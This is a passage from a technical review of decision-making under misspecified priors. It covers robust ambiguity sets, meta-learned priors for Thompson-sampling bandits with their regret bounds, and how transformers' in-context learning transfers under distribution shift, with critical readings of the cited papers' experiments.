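| Random mean return, utility | 3.42 | – | 3.90 | 4.38 |
| Fixed mean return, utility | – | 3.47 | 4.43 | 6.08 |
| 100 simulated assets, Sharpe ratio | – | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| S&P 500, first prior, Sharpe ratio | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.82 | – |
| S&P 500, second prior, Sharpe ratio | 0.66 | −0.24 | 1.15 | – |

The one-time method did better in every comparison, but there is reason to doubt that robustness explains this. In the test with a random mean return, the wrong prior gave a probability of 0.5 to the lowest possible return, 0.01, and 0.05 to the highest, 0.46. The true distribution reversed these two probabilities. One would expect an adversary to put even more weight on the low return and make the investor's mistake worse. Yet a ball with a radius of 0.001 nats closed half the gap to the investor who knew the true distribution, and increasing the radius tenfold changed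 almost nothing.

The published algorithm suggests another explanation. It takes a gradient step to adjust the prior's probabilities and then applies softmax, which exponentiates each number and rescales the results to add up to one. Applying softmax to probabilities makes them more equal. One pass turns 0.5 and 0.05 into about 0.27 and 0.17, and after a few passes all five probabilities are close to 0.2. With a step size of 0.00001, the gradient hardly affects this. If the experiments ran the algorithm as published, the "worst-case" prior was nearly uniform. A uniform prior is 0.29 nats from the wrong prior, far outside the ball, and raises the average expected return from 0.15 to 0.25.

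The same problem could explain the gains on real stocks. Equal probabilities would raise the average expected return from about zero to 4% under the first prior and 5% under the second. The data covered only the 326 companies that stayed in the index from 2015 to 2024, and this selection probably favoured optimistic investors.

The step-by-step baseline was also weak. It held a constant share of wealth in the stock and never learned from prices, so the comparison mixes the effect of the adversary with the effect of learning. Its formula used the lowest mean return in the ball for every position. If that return is below the interest rate, the formula gives a short position, even though the worst case for a short position is a high return. A properly cautious investor would often have held no stock instead, so these short positions may explain the negative Sharpe ratios.

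A separate test used a system with ten state variables, ten unknown drift parameters and a quadratic cost. A controller that estimated the drift from one short run and treated the estimate as exact fell short of a fully informed controller by 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.0. The robust controller fell short by 0.8 to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and did worse at larger radii. The only error in its prior was that it was twice as wide as the true distribution. Blanchet and colleagues did not test an ordinary Bayesian controller with the same prior, so the improvement may come from averaging over possible drifts rather than from the adversary.

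### Building sets from a posterior

A robust Markov decision process needs an ambiguity set for each state-action pair. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) builds these sets from a Bayesian posterior, an approach that had received little study. It measures the distance between two distributions as the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

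In their example, one action can lead to three states, and the data contain 3, 2 and 5 transitions to them. A standard set uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution. For n observations, S states, A actions and an error probability of δ, its radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

At 90% confidence this comes to 1.05, so the adversary can move just over half of the probability. Petrik and Russell instead start from a uniform prior, draw many transition probabilities from the posterior, and find the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws. Here that ball's radius is about 0.6.

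They tighten the result further by noting that the planner doesn't need a set that is safe for every possible value function. It is enough to have a safe lower bound on pᵀv for the value function v that the planner ends up using. Their algorithm, RSVF, computes a value function, builds sets that are safe for it, solves the problem again, and continues until the sets are also safe for the latest value function. This may never finish, in which case the planner can fall back on the posterior balls. If only the third state has any value, the three methods give these lower bounds on the probability of reaching it:

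| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball | 0 |
| Posterior ball | 0.15 |
| RSVF | 0.22 |

The true probability in the example is 0.5. In tests on a single transition with a 95% confidence target, RSVF overestimated the return 5% of the time, as intended. The Hoeffding and posterior balls never did, so they were more cautious than necessary. In two complete decision problems, the standard RiverSwim benchmark and a model of controlling a species' population, none of the robust methods ever overestimated the return, so even RSVF was too cautious there.

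In the single-transition tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that their method used, so the results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The 95% guarantee is calculated under the posterior, and a misleading prior can produce a small set that excludes the true probabilities.

### When the simulator leaves something out

Simulators make this problem worse because they can produce almost unlimited data. Suppose a simulator leaves out wet floors, and its delivery robot slips on 1% of steps. The real robot slips on 30% of its steps on wet floors. After a million simulated steps, a 95% posterior interval for the slip rate runs from about 0.98% to 1.02%. More simulation would narrow the interval around 1%, which is still the wrong rate for wet floors.

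Petrik and Russell assume that the recorded transitions come from the true process, which simulated transitions do not. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates a posterior over the dynamics throughout training and shows that the posterior converges to the true dynamics of the training environment. If that environment is a simulator without wet floors, the policy becomes nearly optimal for dry floors and loses the protection that an uncertain posterior gave it.

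A KL ball around the prior cannot add a slip rate of 30% if the prior allows only rates below 5%. The one-time adversary of Blanchet and colleagues also leaves the dynamics unchanged for each value of the unknown parameter, so it cannot introduce a floor that is dry in the morning and wet in the afternoon. In their one simulation with a mean return that varied over time, the one-time method came closer to the best policy than the step-by-step method at every radius they tried, but this comparison doesn't show how much either method gained over ordinary Bayes.

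Uncertainty sets defined separately for each step can cover some of what a simulator omits. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) treats a simulator as the nominal model and puts a ball around its transition probabilities for each state and action, with a radius that the designer chooses. A total variation ball with a radius of 0.29 would include the wet floor. But the adversary could then make every floor wet at every step, and the robot might stay still. If the simulator has no state for a fallen robot, no ball around its transition probabilities can add one. The designer also needs evidence from real floors to know that 0.29 is the right radius, because a radius estimated from simulated data would be close to zero.

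## Bandit learning with a prior estimated from earlier tasks

A news website can form a prior without a simulator by studying how earlier visitors behaved. It recommends one article at a time to each new visitor and records only whether the visitor clicks. To earn many clicks, it must balance recommending topics that look promising against trying new ones. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call the available actions arms. If a visitor leaves after ten recommendations, the site has little time to recover from a bad prior.

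A popular method for such problems is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933 for clinical trials. At each step, the site does the following:

1. It updates its prior with the visitor's clicks so far.
2. It draws one possible set of click rates from the posterior.
3. It recommends the topic with the highest rate in that draw.

The site therefore tries any topic that might be the best, and does so less often as the data count against it.

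*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies a site that estimates its prior from early visitors and uses it for later ones. Each visitor is a separate task, and learning across tasks this way is called meta-learning.

### What a wrong prior can cost

Let P be the true distribution of click rates among visitors and P′ the site's estimate of it. H is the number of recommendations per visitor, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two arms. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that using P′ instead of P changes the expected total reward by at most

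$$2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot B$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The table shows the bound for a distance of 0.01 and B = 1:

| Recommendations per visitor | Most clicks lost | Share of all possible clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% |

The bound is uninformative from 50 recommendations onwards, since the site can't lose more than one click per recommendation. But it holds for priors of any shape and any number of arms, and a similar bound with an extra logarithmic factor covers Gaussian priors, under which B has no limit.

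The theorem measures sensitivity to errors in the prior. It applies to every true prior within a given total variation distance of the estimate, so it gives a guarantee over the whole ball of such priors. But the site still runs ordinary Thompson sampling with the estimated prior, without computing the worst prior in the ball or looking for a rule that would do better against it.

### How an error in the prior changes the data

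The proof compares two sites that face the same visitors, one using P and the other P′. The sites start with similar priors, but once they recommend different articles, they collect different data, and their posteriors can diverge further.

Suppose first that both sites have recorded the same history. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the posterior, so the two sites' recommendation probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do. But the posteriors can be much further apart than the priors. Say P′ gives a probability of 1% to a type of visitor who doesn't exist. This type would always produce a certain pattern of clicks, which real visitors produce 1% of the time. After that pattern, the posterior probability of the nonexistent type under P′ is about 0.5. However, only one visitor in a hundred produces the pattern, so the average gap between the posteriors is small.

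Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the priors are a distance ε apart, the posteriors are at most 2ε apart on average over the histories that the site with the correct prior would collect. Once the click rates are fixed, each history has the same probability under both priors, so the joint distributions of click rates and histories are also ε apart. Replacing the wrong prior's distribution of histories with the correct prior's adds at most another ε.

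Each step therefore adds at most 2ε to the probability that the two sites diverge, for a total of at most 2Hε over H steps. If they do diverge, the site with the wrong prior loses at most B on each of the H steps, so its expected loss from divergence is at most 2H²εB.

The second part of this argument often greatly overestimates the loss. Suppose every visitor clicks on half of the sports articles and on no politics articles, but the site's prior gives a 1% probability to visitors who click on every politics article. Recommending sports articles gives no information about politics, so the site has a 1% chance of trying politics at each step, and a 9.6% chance of trying it at least once in ten steps. A single try reveals the mistake, so the expected loss is only about 0.05 clicks, while the bound is 1.

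### A problem in which the cost is quadratic

Simchowitz and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss grows with H². One of many ordinary arms gives a reward of almost 1, and the others give almost nothing. A special arm gives a reward of exactly 1 with probability ε, and otherwise gives a tiny reward that encodes which ordinary arm is the good one.

With the correct prior, Thompson sampling tries the special arm with probability ε at each step, because that arm might be the best one. Trying it once reveals the best arm, whatever the reward, and the learner then gets a reward of nearly 1 at every later step. Under the wrong prior, the special arm has no chance of being best, so the learner never tries it. The learner is also unlikely to find the best arm by guessing, because there are far more arms than steps. The expected loss is about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. For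 H = 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the loss is about 5 and the bound is 20.

The wrong prior here is only ε away from the true prior in total variation, but it assigns zero probability to something that can happen, so no KL ball of finite radius around it contains the true prior.

*Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization* (Azizi, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) adapts both bounds to problems where only the final choice matters, as when a company tests several website designs and then adopts one. After n rounds of testing, a wrong prior can reduce the expected quality of the chosen design by at most 2nεB, and the paper's lower bound is again about a quarter of this.

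### Other algorithms and longer horizons

The upper bound extends to any algorithm whose actions respond smoothly to its posterior. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if moving the posterior by some distance moves the action probabilities by at most n times that distance. For such an algorithm, the bound is 2nH²εB. Thompson sampling has n = 1, and a version that makes k draws and picks the arm with the highest value in any of them has n = k. No such n exists for a rule that always picks one particular arm if the prior gives any probability to that arm being best, because an arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse the rule's decision.

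The constant can be very large for algorithms that plan ahead. Simchowitz and colleagues test one that simulates the reward from each arm and estimates how much this information would improve the next choice. With 20 arms and the paper's settings, its n is 4,600. At ten steps and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 9,200, although the learner can earn at most 10.

Over a long horizon, a learner can usually recover from a wrong prior if that prior gives the truth some probability, a condition known informally as a grain of truth. But we can't tell from this how much the learner loses before it recovers. The H² bound covers short tasks, which end before the data can correct the prior.

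If the model excludes the truth, even unlimited time may not help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling with two arms and a wrong model. Depending on the problem, the learner's beliefs may settle on one arm, settle on either arm by chance, or fluctuate forever. In some of these cases, the average regret never disappears.

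### How many tasks it takes to learn a prior

Simchowitz and colleagues first consider click rates that follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. One recommendation per visitor is not enough to estimate α and β. If half of all visitors click, it could be that every visitor clicks half the time, or that half of them always click and the rest never do. A second recommendation on the same topic distinguishes the two cases because it shows how often the same visitor clicks twice.

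Suppose half of all recommendations lead to a click, and 30% of visitors click both times. The variance of the click rate is then 0.30 − 0.50² = 0.05, which corresponds to Beta(2, 2). With 100 visitors, the standard error of this variance is about 0.025. An estimate one standard error too low gives roughly Beta(4.4, 4.4), which is about 0.2 from the true prior in total variation. At that distance, the bound is uninformative after three recommendations. With 10,000 visitors, being off by one standard error gives a distance of about 0.017, and the bound for ten recommendations is 3.5 clicks.

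With A arms, the number of tasks needed to get within a distance ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

$$\frac{A^2\log(A/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

For Gaussian priors, in which the arms' rewards may be correlated, the number is proportional to

$$\frac{A^4+A^3\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The fourth power of A comes from estimating how every pair of arms varies together, and it drops to a square if the covariance is known. The constants of proportionality depend on the true prior, so a designer can't calculate the number of tasks in advance, but the formulas do show how that number grows with task length. If H doubles, ε must fall by a factor of four to keep the same bound on lost reward, which requires 16 times as many tasks.

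### Simulations with learned priors

Simchowitz and colleagues ran their main simulation with six arms and ten steps per task. The arms formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. One learner assumed independent arms with a mean reward of zero. Two others began with an exploration phase to estimate the prior. One of these estimated only the means, and the other also estimated the covariance.

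Both learners soon did better than the one with the wrong prior. After 5,000 exploration tasks, the learner with an estimated covariance performed about as well on later tasks as one that knew the true prior, while the learner with only estimated means levelled off well below it. The learning curves somewhat overstate performance because each point uses the exploration length that turned out best, whereas a real learner would have to choose this length in advance.

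Another simulation had 20 arms, ten steps and 16 possible tasks, four of which made up 90% of cases. A few arms gave little reward but revealed which task the learner was facing. Thompson sampling never chose these arms, even with the correct prior, because they were not the best arm in any task. The look-ahead algorithm used them, and with the correct prior it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. When it had to learn the prior, it soon did about as well. The uniform prior was 0.65 away from the correct prior, which gives a bound of 130 even for Thompson sampling, so the simulation is a weak test of how accurate the bound is.

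### Smaller losses with Gaussian priors

For some Gaussian problems, the loss grows much more slowly with H. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) treats the unknown prior as drawn from a known distribution, called the meta-prior. At the start of each task, the algorithm draws a prior from its current distribution over priors, runs Thompson sampling with it, and then uses the results to update that distribution.

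The analysis assumes that the prior's variance is known and only its mean is unknown. Over m tasks with K arms and H steps each, learning the prior adds regret of order KH²√m, so the average added regret per task shrinks as m grows. In simulations with 20 tasks of 200 steps, the algorithm performed almost as well after a few tasks as one that knew the prior. One of these problems was particularly easy, since the learner only had to find out which of two known priors was correct.

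Like the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, this analysis allows for the largest possible loss on every step after two learners first choose differently. Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2022), in *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, avoid this worst-case allowance with a technique that extends work by Bastani and colleagues on pricing. In the 2022 paper's setting, the reward depends on d unknown numbers that follow a Gaussian prior with unknown mean and covariance. The learner starts each task with some random actions.

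Peleg and colleagues compare this learner with one that knows the true prior. They pair each set of random actions and noise for the first learner with a different set for the second, so that both finish the random phase with the same posterior. The two learners then behave identically, so the wrong prior adds regret only once per task. The bound on the total regret added by having to learn the prior is of order d^(5/2)√(Hm), ignoring logarithms, after an initial phase of about d³ tasks. Making each task four times as long therefore doubles this bound, but multiplies the bound of Kveton and colleagues by 16.

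The lower bound of H²ε/2 still holds, because it uses a prior in which a special arm's reward identifies the best arm, and it assumes far more arms than steps. In the Gaussian problem, a modest number of random actions provides information about all d unknowns. The Gaussian result also requires an estimated prior that is already fairly accurate and no narrower than the true one.

### Tasks with many stages and learned generative models

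*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the approach to tasks in which actions also affect later states. It puts a Gaussian prior on the parameters of the value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. Each task consists of N episodes of H steps. The method improves on learning each task separately after about H² tasks if the prior covariance is known, and after about N²H² tasks if it is unknown. With 100 episodes of ten steps, these figures are 100 and one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations of a recommendation system, after a brief exploration phase, both versions performed nearly as well as a learner with the true prior, so the theory may overstate how many tasks are needed.

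Some systems have no explicit prior to compare with the truth. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a generative model on earlier tasks and use it as the prior. At each step, the model fills in all the outcomes the learner hasn't observed. The learner then fits a policy to the completed data and follows it for one step. The penalty for an imperfect model depends on the model's prediction loss, which developers can measure on past tasks before deployment. For a given excess loss, the penalty per step does not shrink as the task gets longer, so the bound on the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps.

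*Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) gives a regret bound for an algorithm that chooses from the designer's short list of candidate priors during the task. The bound assumes that the true prior is on the list and that the learner knows how likely each candidate is.

### Setting a radius from earlier tasks

Earlier tasks can also help to set the radius of an ambiguity set, because their number determines the sampling error. Peleg and colleagues use this error to widen the estimated prior. They add a margin s to the estimated variance in every direction:

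$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{wide}}=\hat\Sigma+sI$$

The margin is large enough that, with high probability, the widened covariance is at least as wide as the true one. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. A prior that is too narrow can make the learner stop exploring too early. Widening reduces this risk, but the learner still uses a single prior and never computes a worst case.

In practice, the theoretical margin is far too large. Peleg and colleagues simulate 10,000 tasks with five unknown numbers, each with a prior variance of 1. Even at the end of the simulation, their formula gives a margin of about 185. They therefore replaced its leading constant with 10 or 1, which reduces the margin to about 0.76 or 0.08 but loses the guarantee. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives a bound in which a wider prior adds a one-off amount of regret from exploration,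 after which regret grows at a rate that does not depend on the width. This offers some reassurance about wide priors, but the theorem assumes that the wide prior is the true one, so it does not directly cover a prior that someone has widened for safety.

Sampling error is only part of the distance between the estimate and the truth. If the population of tasks changes, the triangle inequality gives

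$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{new}},\hat P)\le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{old}})+\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{old}},\hat P)$$

More data from old tasks reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose the site learned its prior during an election, and 5% of its visitors now belong to a new type. The first term can then be as large as 0.05, which by itself raises the bound for ten recommendations to ten clicks, the most the site could get. Old records can't reveal this change, and a few new ones may not either. An estimate from 100 visitors could easily be wrong by 0.2, which is too imprecise to detect a shift of 0.05. As with the delivery robot's simulator, a radius based only on sampling error would shrink towards zero as old data accumulate and leave the true prior outside the set.

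### When only the mean and variance are known

Earlier tasks may determine the mean and variance of a prior quite well but leave its shape uncertain. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) addresses this problem. Empirical Bayes methods estimate a prior from many related cases and use it to improve the estimate for each one. They move each noisy measurement towards the average of all the cases, and move it further when the noise is larger. The usual 95% interval around the result assumes a Gaussian prior. The robust interval is wide enough to give 95% coverage, averaged over cases, under every prior with the estimated moments.

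Suppose the prior and the measurement noise both have a variance of 1. The usual 95% interval extends 1.39 on either side of the estimate. The worst prior with this variance puts about 89% of its probability at the mean and splits the rest between two points three standard deviations away. Under that prior, the interval contains the true value 93% of the time, and extending it to 1.63 on either side restores 95% coverage. Widening the interval matters more when the data are noisier. If the measurement is almost pure noise, the usual interval extends about 1.96 prior standard deviations on either side of the mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality up to 1/1.96² = 26% of the prior can lie outside it.

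Unlike the bandit theorem, this method considers the worst case over a set of priors. Moment constraints define the set, as in the ecologist's problem, but here the moments come from data. The method protects against assuming the wrong shape for the prior, but if the new cases have a different mean or variance from the old ones, their true prior is outside the set.

### Using the same data twice

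Simchowitz and colleagues use earlier tasks to fit the prior and the current task to update it, so no observation counts twice. A designer who also fits the prior to the current task can become overconfident. Suppose a visitor clicks on three of ten articles. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the designer then uses this posterior as the prior and updates it with the same ten results, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, although there is no new data. When thousands of tasks contribute to the prior, one task has little influence on it and the error is usually small.

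Another problem is that bandit data can bias the prior, even if the site keeps its tasks separate. If a visitor happens to ignore the first two sports articles, Thompson sampling will recommend fewer of them, so the site has less chance to correct a low estimate. If the first two get clicks by luck, it recommends more sport and soon corrects the high estimate. This biases averages over many visitors, and therefore any prior fitted to them. Peleg and colleagues avoid this by fitting the prior only to the random actions at the start of each task, while using every observation to update the posterior within that task.

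In Peleg and colleagues' simulation, the prior mean fitted to the random actions approached the true mean, while the mean fitted to all the data remained biased. Yet the learners that used all the data had lower regret. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the covariance, which needs many observations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learner that used only the random actions also had a widening constant ten times as large.

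## Transformers whose prior is their pretraining tasks

The website in the previous section estimates a prior from earlier visitors and applies Bayes' rule to each new one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to do something close to both without anyone writing down a prior. Developers pretrain it on a large number of tasks. A user then puts a few examples of a new task into its input, and the network predicts the next answer without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

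*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) illustrates in-context learning with a puzzle for ChatGPT in which "Cat" goes with 10 and "Fish" with 25. Given these two examples, ChatGPT replied that many rules would fit. Given two more, it found the rule (multiply the number of letters by the first letter's place in the alphabet, then add 1) and correctly answered 9 for "Bird".

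Tabular foundation models, one practical use of these transformers, take table rows with known outcomes and predict the outcome for a new row. Ma and colleagues cite work by Hollmann and others in which such a model outperformed many standard methods, including tree-based ones. Developers pretrain these models largely on simulated tables, so choosing a simulator also means choosing a prior.

### Why pretraining gives a posterior mean

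Each step of pretraining works as follows:

1. Draw a task from a distribution π.
2. Draw n examples from the task, each an input with its answer, and one further input as the query.
3. Let the network predict the query's answer, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error.

Many tasks could have produced the same examples D. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average answer over all those tasks, with more weight on the tasks that are more likely to have produced D. This is the posterior mean when π is the prior:

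$$g_\pi(x,D)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Y\mid X=x,\,D\,]$$

Suppose each task has an unknown mean θ, and each example is θ plus normal noise with variance 1. If pretraining draws θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean after n examples is their average multiplied by n/(n + 1). A network that sees enough of these tasks learns to multiply the average by this factor without being given the prior or the formula.

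Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can get arbitrarily close to the posterior mean. They assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, and they don't specify how large the network must be.

### The chi-squared transfer bound

Now let the test tasks come from a different distribution, μ. Ma and colleagues assume that expected answers lie between −R and R, and they clip the network's predictions to this range. They measure the excess error, which is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the expected answer under the true task. It is at most

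$$4R\sqrt{\{\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\}\,\mathcal{E}}\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\{g_\pi(X,D)-\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X,\text{task})\}^2\big]$$

Here the training error 𝓔 means the amount by which the network's error on new tasks from π exceeds that of the exact posterior mean. The first term accounts for the network's failure to match the posterior mean, and the second for the posterior mean's own error on the test tasks.

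Suppose all the test tasks belong to one type that makes up a share s of pretraining. The chi-squared divergence is then 1/s − 1. With R = 1, the first term is:

| Share of pretraining | Divergence | Training error 0.0001 | Training error 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| None | Infinite | No guarantee | No guarantee |

If the divergence is finite, more pretraining and a larger network can bring the training error, and therefore the first term, arbitrarily close to zero. The term scales with the square root of the training error, so reducing the term tenfold requires a hundredfold reduction in the error.

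The proof is short. The squared distance from the network to the truth is at most twice the squared distance from the network to the posterior mean, plus twice the squared distance from the posterior mean to the truth. The last part is the second term of the bound. For the rest, let Z be the network's average squared distance from the posterior mean on a given task. Its average over pretraining tasks is exactly 𝓔. Averaging over test tasks instead multiplies the weight of each task by the ratio μ/π, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

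$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[Z\,\frac{\mu}{\pi}\Big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z^2]\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu}{\pi}\Big)^2\Big]}$$

The last average equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. Both predictions lie between −R and R, so Z is at most 4R² and the average of Z² is at most 4R²𝓔. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2R√((χ² + 1)𝓔), and doubling this bound gives the first term.

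For a type of task with a 1% share, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The average of Z on that type can't exceed 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which contributes 0.02 to the bound instead of 0.4. Some other shifts do need the square root. Suppose the network matches the posterior mean on all but one task in 40,000, where Z has its largest possible value of 4. The training error is still 0.0001. A test distribution at divergence 99 can make these rare failures much more common, raising their share to about 5% and the average of Z to about 0.2, which is almost exactly the most the theorem allows.

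For test tasks outside the support of pretraining, the divergence is infinite, as it was for the different address in the email example. Further pretraining on the same distribution doesn't help, because the training loss doesn't constrain the network's predictions for tasks that never appear in training. In the function classes that Ma and colleagues analyse, every pretraining task draws its inputs from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a familiar rule if its inputs come from a different distribution.

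### When the posterior mean is already robust

The second term depends on the prior and the number of examples, but not on the network. The table shows this term, without the factor of 2, for the task of estimating θ. It compares the narrow prior above with a broad prior with variance 25, on usual tasks (θ drawn from the narrow distribution) and on tasks where θ is 5.

| Prior | Usual tasks, 4 examples | θ = 5, 4 examples | Usual tasks, 100 examples | θ = 5, 100 examples |
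|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.200 | 1.160 | 0.0099 | 0.0123 |
| Broad | 0.245 | 0.248 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The narrow prior has a large error on the unusual task with four examples, but with 100 examples the choice of prior hardly matters because the data outweigh either one.

The Bayes rule for the broad prior is also the Gamma-minimax rule for the set of priors under which θ² averages 25 or less. A rule that multiplies the average of the examples by a factor w has error (1 − w)²θ² + w²/n, so its average error depends on the prior only through the average of θ². The Bayes rule for the broad prior has this form, and its average error is at most 0.248 under every prior in the set. No other rule does better than 0.248 under the broad prior. A developer could therefore obtain the Gamma-minimax rule by ordinary pretraining on the broad distribution, with no adversary. This result relies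 on squared error and normal noise, and in other problems the worst-case prior may look nothing like a wide bell curve.

Ma and colleagues prove a more general result for networks that learn unknown functions. Their pretraining distribution mixes functions with different levels of smoothness, and smoother functions are easier to learn. The network isn't told how smooth a new function is. If the smoothness is β and the function has d inputs, the excess error is at most a constant times

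$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

This holds for every test distribution in a chi-squared ball around the pretraining functions of that smoothness. The constant doesn't depend on the ball's radius, but a larger ball requires a larger network and more pretraining data. If the function depends on only one combination of its inputs, and pretraining includes such functions, d drops to 1. Ten times as many examples then cut the bound by a factor of 6.3 instead of 2.8, for five inputs and β = 2.

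They also prove that, if the ratio between the test and pretraining distributions is bounded, no predictor can achieve a faster rate, even one designed with full knowledge of the test distribution. A worst-case rule could therefore improve only the constant. In this sense, an ordinary Bayesian predictor is already robust over the ball if there are many examples and the baseline prior is broad enough to include the new tasks. With four examples, the constant can still matter a great deal, as the 1.160 in the table shows.

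### Tests on shifted functions

Ma and colleagues pretrained a network the size of GPT-2 medium on functions that depend on five inputs only through one combination of them. Training took about 17 hours on 12 graphics processors and used 115 million sequences, each with 30 examples and a query. The random coefficients that determine each function's overall shape ranged from −1 to 1 in pretraining and from 0 to 1 in the shifted test. Across 100,000 random test functions, the errors with and without the shift remained close, and both fell as the functions became smoother.

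This is better than the bound suggests. The shift confines each coefficient to half its usual range, so with K such coefficients the divergence from pretraining functions of the same smoothness is 2^K − 1. For ten coefficients that is 1,023, and with R = 1 and a training error of 0.0001 the bound's first term alone would be 1.28. However, the researchers did not compare the network with one pretrained on the shifted functions, so the test doesn't show how much a better prior would have helped.

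*Universal priors* (2026) applies transformers to empirical Bayes problems and compares them with a strong classical method, which fits a prior of any shape to the measurements by maximum likelihood. Pretraining draws a new prior for each sequence of measurements, so the network learns from a wide range of priors. On sequences of 512 measurements, the length used in pretraining, all the transformers had lower regret than the classical method under both test priors. Their regret continued to fall on longer sequences, although it may eventually level off. Two test priors are too few to show robustness over a whole set of priors.

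### Heavier-tailed pretraining

A prior can give positive probability to every task and still be too narrow for the chi-squared bound to be useful. If pretraining draws θ from a normal distribution with variance 1, a normal test distribution with the same mean and a variance of 2 or more has infinite chi-squared divergence from it, because the ratio μ/π grows too quickly in the tails. Drawing θ from a Student's t distribution instead keeps the divergence finite for every normal test distribution, because its tails are heavier.

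Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examine what heavier tails gain and cost. They bound how far the exact posterior remains from the true task θ* after T examples. The main part of the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

The logarithm is larger for tasks to which pretraining gives less density. The table shows it for a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with variance 1:

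| True task θ* | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

At θ* = 10, pretraining on the normal distribution would need about five times as many examples to reach the same bound. At θ* = 1, the normal distribution has a slight advantage.

Heavy tails are a disadvantage when pretraining uses a limited number of tasks, N, because a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains a few extreme tasks that vary greatly from one sample to the next. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the error on the sampled tasks and the error on new ones. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, but it also includes a factor that depends on how heavy the tails are. For 1,000 tasks and a failure probability of 0.001, this factor is about 32 for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and 2.2 for one with ten.

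They tested these predictions on small transformers. In the main test, each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a context of 64 points. They drew the pretraining coefficients from normal or heavy-tailed Student's t distributions with equal variance, then moved the mean of the test tasks away from zero. With unlimited pretraining tasks, networks pretrained on the normal distribution had the lowest error for small shifts, while those pretrained on the heavy-tailed distributions had the lowest error for large ones. With few pretraining tasks, the networks pretrained on heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on shifted tasks.

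Other tests add some detail:

- For a random process that drifts back towards a mean, heavy tails helped on shifted tasks and cost little on ordinary ones.
- For a process with long memory, the error on unshifted tasks tripled when the number of pretraining tasks fell from 5,000 to 500. With shorter memory it barely changed.
- Giving more weight to rare pretraining tasks brought a small improvement under large shifts for Student's t distributions, and almost none for another family of distributions.
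- Changing the variance of a normal pretraining distribution affected only unshifted tasks, on which a larger variance did worse.

The linear test may not support Azizian and Hasan's explanation for it. Under the normal prior, the exact posterior mean is a ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the coefficients towards zero. After 63 examples its excess error would be about 0.04, whether the coefficient vector has a length of 3 or 10. The exact predictor is therefore robust to these shifts at the full context length, and their ridge baseline stayed constant as the shift grew. If the network pretrained on normal tasks did worse, the likely reason is that it had trained on too few extreme tasks to match the posterior mean on them. Ma and colleagues' first term covers this kind of failure, and heavy tails reduce it by supplying more extreme tasks for training.

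### Adjusting attention after pretraining

A developer can also correct a network after pretraining. A transformer combines the examples in its input by giving each one an attention weight. It computes these weights from scores divided by a number, the attention temperature. A higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. (This is separate from the temperature that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word.)

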